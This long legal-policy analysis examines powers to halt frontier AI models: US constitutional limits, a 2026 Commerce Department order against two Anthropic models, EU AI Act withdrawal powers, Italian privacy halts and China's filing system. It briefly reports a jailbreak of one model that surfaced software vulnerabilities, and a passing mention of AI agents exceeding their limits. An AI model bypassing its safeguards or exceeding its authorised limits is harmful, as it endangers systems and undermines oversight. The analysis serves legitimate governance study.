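A halt order could face an even harder test. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. An official who halted a model for breaking into computer networks would probably rely on *Arcara*. The comparison would be much weaker if the official objected to the model's answers.

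### What commentators predict

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) predicts that courts would allow Congress to require approval for frontier models. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but not weights, which no human can read as a message. They compare weights to object code and claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel left that question open, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

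They expect courts to protect much of what people produce with language models, as an extension of the user's speech. But they think courts could still uphold a licensing scheme if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify a refusal.

The level of scrutiny would depend on what the license tested. If a rule ignores the content of speech, the government must show that it serves an important interest. A rule aimed at particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to prove. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon might count as aiming at content. Mark and Scher think such a requirement could still survive in court, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof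 that an attack was imminent. They concede that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make choices that the First Amendment protects when they select training data, refine a model or filter its answers. On that view, a regulator that demanded changes to a model's behavior might be editing speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but advises Congress to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. This seems sensible, since a court could otherwise suspend the whole scheme just when officials needed it.

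Congress would also have to state the power clearly in the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher infer that no existing agency could create a general AI license on its own. The FRONTIER Act's express power to halt models would probably be clear enough, but a general instruction to promote AI safety would not.

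Even with a clear statute, ordinary rulemaking could take too long. Mark and Scher list two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a comment period that commonly lasts 30 to 60 days. Together these can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Congress can shorten or waive these steps, but the agency would still have to explain its criteria well enough to satisfy a court. The lack of an agreed safety test is therefore a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

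### The administration's position

President Trump has rejected new regulation while claiming that he can already stop dangerous AI. On September 14, 2026, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he also dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity and argued that restrictions would help China. Vice President JD Vance's objection was closer to the argument about capture. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

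Trump boasted in the same post that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reported this claim alongside the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a risk and the temporary ban on one of its advanced models. So the president opposes a licensing law but approves of halting models, unlike opponents who want officials to have neither power.

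His administration has also been inconsistent in its conduct. Trump called off the first signing of his AI order in May after his former adviser David Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The version he signed on June 2 disclaimed any mandatory license, yet OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 later that month at the government's request. In the opinion article *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Democratic congressman Liccardo noted that the National Security Agency was installing Anthropic's model on its classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it from its own computers.

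Trump also claimed that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. CBS News could not tell which powers he meant, and most older federal statutes are poorly suited to dangerous frontier models.

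## The June 2026 order that halted two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's June 12, 2026, order to Anthropic is the best test so far of whether officials can stop a frontier model without a licensing law. Anthropic had released its two most capable models three days earlier, and it took both offline within hours of receiving the order. Commerce did this by requiring a license for models that were already on the market.

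### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is especially good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against uses such as hacking.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that Commerce did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models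 for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

The shutdown ended in two stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

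### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that a researcher at Amazon reported the jailbreak for Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

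*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both sides' versions of events. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

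Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government, had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

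Outsiders can't determine how serious the flaw was. HEAL Security reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. Finding flaws in order to fix them is ordinary defensive work. But an attacker can use the same list of flaws, and one demonstration doesn't show the worst a technique can do. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, also had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw.

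The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic got a warning. Its June 12 statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. If Sacks is right, the company turned down roughly the opportunity that federal law gives most license holders before a suspension; otherwise, Commerce began with its strongest measure.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, gave Congress a little more detail in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing office.

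Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the June order, because the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the dispute over its contract terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on February 27 and issued it on March 3, according to Gulf Times. He welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to get rid of Anthropic.

The courts have split on the designation, which was made under two statutes. In August a California judge found that the designation under one statute was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In late September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court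 to rehear that case, and on November 18 the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

### A license requirement after the release

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that a given export now needs a license. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They usually concern sales to specific customers, the government keeps them private, and a broader public rule often follows. Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world, though it found nothing new in the use of a letter.

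Anthropic had lawfully launched its models without a license, so Commerce had nothing to suspend, unlike the FAA with the DC-10. Commerce instead imposed a new license requirement for serving foreign users, which covered models already in use. Anthropic did not hold that license, so serving those users became unlawful at once.

Anthropic could apply for a license through a Commerce website, HEAL Security reported, but Commerce never granted one, so the license requirement worked as a ban while it lasted. Commerce exempted the listed organizations on June 26 and dropped the requirement on June 30.

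Officials can issue an "is informed" letter without proposing a rule or taking public comments. Kessler also testified that the letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review license applications. Commerce could therefore impose the license requirement alone, but Anthropic might have needed four departments to agree before it could get a license. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick backed the letter with a threat of criminal charges. That threat gave the company good reason to cut off too many users rather than too few.

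### The two authorities Commerce cited

Commerce relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. HEAL Security reported that Commerce had never used this provision against a commercially available AI model.

In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members questioned whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) of the Act before treating the models as emerging technology. Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not, since he said the order did not go through interagency review and did not have to. Commerce would presumably argue that Congress allowed interim controls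 for urgent cases.

The second authority, section 744.22 of the export regulations, fits the facts less well. It lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the section covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

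One argument for the wider ban is that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name. Lutnick seems to have had something like this in mind when he mentioned "diversion risks" in his letter of June 26. But this is a better argument for checking customers' identities than for cutting off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company already knew.

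### Whether using a model is an export

Even if both authorities applied, Commerce could restrict only exports, reexports and transfers of the models. Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone type a question into Fable 5 counts as any of these.

Exporting an item ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country. A programmer in Toronto who uses an American model sends a question to a server and gets back an answer. Reddie notes that developers such as Anthropic typically keep the weights on servers in the United States, so the programmer can use the model without it leaving the country.

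Under a separate rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If an engineer in California hands controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as shipping them to China.

For a user in the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "releases" a model by letting someone use it. Harvard Law Review argues that it does not, because a release must reveal the technology itself. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

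Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation: they send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary software's machine-readable object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make answering questions one.

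Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the models' answers are themselves the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and equipment and software for cyberattacks can be controlled items. An answer explaining how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and the developer clearly releases it to whoever asked. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, a fact the two sides disputed. Commerce's letter also restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs.

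The regulations also exclude software that its maker has widely disseminated. Commerce would therefore have to argue that Anthropic released Fable 5 to each foreign user without publishing it, even though the company had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce could say that customers only used the model and never got a copy to pass on, but that would make it harder to call their use a release.

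Weights are a much better fit, because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, and giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a deemed export. But a control on weights would have done little about the jailbreak, because ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein thinks such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including some needed to fix the problem.

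Commerce had a rule on model weights that it had chosen not to enforce. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce only announced a plan to rescind the rule in May 2025, the law firm Pillsbury notes, although several accounts say the Trump administration rescinded it then. BIS formally rescinded the rule in an interim rule on November 16, 2026, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

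Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, with access to the authorities the letter cited, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Review's view seems closer to right for ordinary users, while Commerce's position is fairly strong for employees who handle the weights.

### What Congress and the courts did

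The U.S. House of Representatives had already passed a bill to fill the gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access in the same way as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, when the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet, whether from Toronto or Texas, would probably meet that definition if the model was a controlled item.

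The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The vote suggests that House members thought the existing Act did not clearly cover remote use, although some may only have wanted to remove doubt. The Senate Banking Committee has the House bill and a companion that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three other export bills to the annual defense bill. This bill was not among them and, like the other pending bills, will lapse in January if the Senate does not pass it.

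One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced American chips, Lau and colleagues reported. Controlling access to chips is different from controlling who can use a model on an American server. Commerce's interim rule of November 16 also concerns chips, and requires a license to send them to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS addressed remote use in that rule by controlling a physical shipment, which raises none of the doubts about what counts as a release.

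The House members' letter of June 18 had less effect. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick 12 questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, and what it would take to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26, but no reply appears to have become public. In July, Obernolte and Lieu each introduced a bill that would create an express power to halt models.

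The only lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to the model they used to build its products, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

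Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so Commerce could send another such letter and face the same objections. Anthropic, which had good reason to want a quick settlement, did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

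### How the order compares with suspending a license

The table compares the June order with an emergency suspension of an aircraft certificate. The facts of the suspension are from the DC-10 case, and the appeal rules are from current law.

| | Aircraft certificate | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Reason to believe that the aircraft may not meet the certificate's requirements | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use or diversion |
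| Evidence | Cracked pylon mountings on several aircraft | No specifics in the letter; verbal evidence, by Anthropic's account |
| Scope | Every DC-10 on the American register, whoever flew it | Foreign nationals everywhere, but no Americans |
| Hearing | Appeal to a separate agency, with a five-day review of whether an emergency exists | No independent review short of a lawsuit |
| Conditions for return | A finding that the aircraft meets the requirements | None published |

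Commerce's standard was not much vaguer than the FAA's, and both let officials act on a risk before they had proved it. But Commerce's standard had little to do with the reported danger. The FAA, worried about cracked metal, asked whether the aircraft was still airworthy. The administration was worried that a jailbreak would help people break into computers, but it used a rule about foreign military intelligence.

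There was no hearing partly because of the statute. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the protections for license holders and the usual rules for court review. A company can still claim that Commerce exceeded its powers, as Legion did, or that it violated the Constitution. But courts took about five months to decide one of Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon and nearly seven to decide the other, while the June order lasted less than three weeks.

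Nobody outside the negotiations knows what Anthropic did to get its models back. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details. Axios reported that it was unclear how the parties had addressed the jailbreak. OpenAI or Google could therefore learn little from this episode about how to avoid a similar order. By contrast, Boeing's competitors could read exactly what the FAA required before the 737 MAX flew again.

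Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Trump's June executive order. The threat is credible because an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and few developers would risk criminal charges to test it in court.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, and it stopped the models completely only because Anthropic could not tell which users those were. Such an order would work less well against a developer that could, because the developer could cut off foreign users and go on serving Americans. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute would still have been shut out, while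 an American criminal with the same jailbreak could have kept using Fable 5. A license suspension would have applied to the models themselves, whatever their users' nationality.

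## EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers don't need a license to put a frontier model on the market, but the Act expressly empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to investigate them, tell them to withdraw a model and fine them for refusing. American law treats cars in a similar way.

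### Duties and investigations

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause serious and widespread harm. Article 51 in the European Commission's edition of the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

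Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan their computing power well in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so the notice could arrive before training ends. The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

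Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarizes. Every developer must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but models with systemic risk are not.

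These duties function much like license conditions in aviation, because they continue after release and a breach gives the Commission grounds to act. But they mostly concern how a developer manages risk, and the Act sets no level of danger at which a model becomes unlawful.

Under Article 90, a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree to send the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

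Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information by a deadline. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can carry out the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts.

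Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), evaluators may ask for a model's source code, its weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what they tested. American officials who can only halt a model might struggle to get evidence this good.

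### The power to "request" a withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are backed by Article 101, under which the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

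A request still has less immediate force than the suspension of a license. A developer that ignores a request breaks the law, but the Commission must complete a separate proceeding before it can fine the company. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which in EU law usually build up until a company complies, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission may therefore have no clear way to penalize a developer for each further day it fails to comply.

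The Act sets a lower threshold for the Commission's strongest measures than for a milder one. The Commission must evaluate a model and have a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request steps against a systemic risk, but it can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall if it finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality would probably still oblige it to choose a milder measure if one would work.

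The AI Office can also open a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests anything. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. These commitments resemble license conditions, but the Commission obtains them only after it has identified a problem.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that, on first examination, the evidence points to one. This standard is close to the one the FAA used to ground the DC-10.

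A developer would have some grounds for challenging in court an interim order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission put the power to issue such orders in its own procedural rules, under articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. A court might decide that such an order goes beyond procedure. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as grounds for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

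The infringement requirement could also hinder the Commission in an emergency, because a dangerous capability is not in itself an infringement. If a model could disable hospital networks, the Commission would have to show that the developer had neglected a duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce that risk. If the developer had met its duties, the Commission might be unable to impose interim measures, though it could still make an ordinary request under Article 93.

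### The developer's rights

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can act immediately but must hear the developer as soon as possible afterward.

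A fine requires more steps. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Suing the Commission doesn't automatically suspend its decision, but a judge can suspend it. Anthropic had much less protection against the Commerce Department's order in June 2026.

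### What recall means for a model

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (the applications that companies build from models) but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market when it is in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the organizations that use it, or taking it out of service, or disabling it. The Commission and the courts would presumably adapt these definitions to models.

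For a model offered through an API, withdrawal and recall differ little in practice. The developer withdraws the model by refusing new customers and recalls it by cutting off existing ones, and it can do both from its own servers. But the Act governs the EU market, so the developer could probably comply by blocking European users and keep serving everyone else.

To withdraw an open-weight model, the developer would take down its own files and ask other sites to remove their copies. A recall might add little more than a public warning, because the developer cannot retrieve or disable copies that people have already downloaded. The developer could ask those people to delete their copies, but the Commission could not compel them to do so under Article 93, which applies only to the model's provider, normally the developer. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures, so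 the Commission could hardly fine a developer that had done everything possible.

### Before and without release

The Commission will usually have to build its case after a model is on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then.

It is less clear whether the Act covers internal deployment. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on a recital in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that used an unreleased frontier model in a Paris office might be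 covered.

But the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", so a developer that used the model only in California could argue that it had placed nothing on the EU market. And recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reported. The early notification duty supports her view, but the exclusion for research and development counts against it. That exclusion could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI was still testing its agents.

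The Act does require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before sale. The assessment checks the system against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking found on many European products. Most providers can assess their own systems, but for some products, including certain medical devices, an independent "notified body" must issue a certificate. This certificate works like a licence, because the body can later suspend or withdraw it.

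National authorities have a separate power under Article 83 to have a high-risk system restricted, recalled or withdrawn if its provider fails to correct a missing CE marking or declaration. The high-risk rules are still being phased in. Once they apply, a company will have to assess a program that sorts job applications before selling it, but the developer of the underlying general-purpose model will not have to go through a comparable procedure.

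### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, although older models have a transition period. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29.

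One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq reported that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission withheld the recipients' names. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether they included OpenAI or Anthropic.

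Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, wrote that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 91 requires developers to supply the information whether or not the request is called simple, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't.

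In September, after several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission also said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments, so it may not yet be ready to carry out the evaluations that Article 92 allows.

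The Commission was reviewing the companies' replies in October and had not established any breach. By early December the AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. The Commission does not appear to have announced any model evaluation, fine or withdrawal request under these powers.

### Italy's halts of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy had already halted two AI services under privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 58(2)(f) lets national authorities limit or ban processing, whether or not the company holds a license.

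On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, poor information for users and the absence of age checks. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices, gave people a way to object to training on their data and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

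The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. They also found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, which suggests that many people kept using ChatGPT.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, without setting an end date. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on January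 20, and people in Italy could still download them or use the model through another company.

These halts were quick, but their legal basis had little to do with dangerous capabilities. If a developer handled personal data lawfully, the Garante would have no grounds to stop a model that was good at breaking into computers. The Garante would also find it harder to repeat its 2023 order, because OpenAI now has an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users. The Irish authority therefore normally takes the lead, and the Garante could act alone only in an emergency and for up to three months.

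### Whether a regulator needs a license

The AI Act shows that lawmakers can create a withdrawal power without first requiring a license. They can also obtain much of what a license provides, including a known company to contact, continuing duties and access to evidence. The main thing the EU gives up is a rule that keeps a model off the market while doubts remain. A European developer can release its model without first satisfying the regulator, as a license applicant must, and the Commission then has to find a reason to stop it.

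It is still unclear whether the Commission could stop a model quickly over the developer's objection. OpenAI cooperated with the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and no developer has yet refused a withdrawal request under the AI Act. The Commission's record under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, suggests that fines can work slowly. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's search results in March 2024. According to etailment, it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for breaches of that law, and Google changed how it displayed search results in September. If proceedings against an AI developer took as long, the model could become obsolete before the Commission imposed a fine.

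## China's filing and registration system as a revocable permission

China comes closer than the EU to requiring permission before release. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and an app store may reject the product if it has no filing. But Chinese law does not treat the filing as a license, and the rules give officials few grounds for canceling a filing.

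### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

Algorithm filing is the oldest of three procedures that people often confuse. It comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, which took effect in March 2022. These rules are mainly for products such as news feeds, short-video apps and search engines, but they also cover algorithms that generate content. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", roughly the power to shape what people think or get them to act together.

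Generative AI service filing, often called large-model filing, came with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in August 2023. Article 17 repeats the phrase about public opinion and requires providers of such services to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. The article doesn't mention a separate filing for the service itself, but the CAC runs one under the Measures and publishes a national list. Few public chatbots seem to fall outside these requirements. When the CAC announced an enforcement campaign in April 2026, it insisted that all generative AI services complete the required procedures, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動*.

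Registration is a lighter procedure for an application that runs on a model somebody has already filed.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Provider of a covered algorithm | Provider of a service whose model has no filing yet | Provider of an application that directly calls a filed model |
| Office | National or provincial CAC | National CAC, through the local office | Local CAC office |
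| When | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
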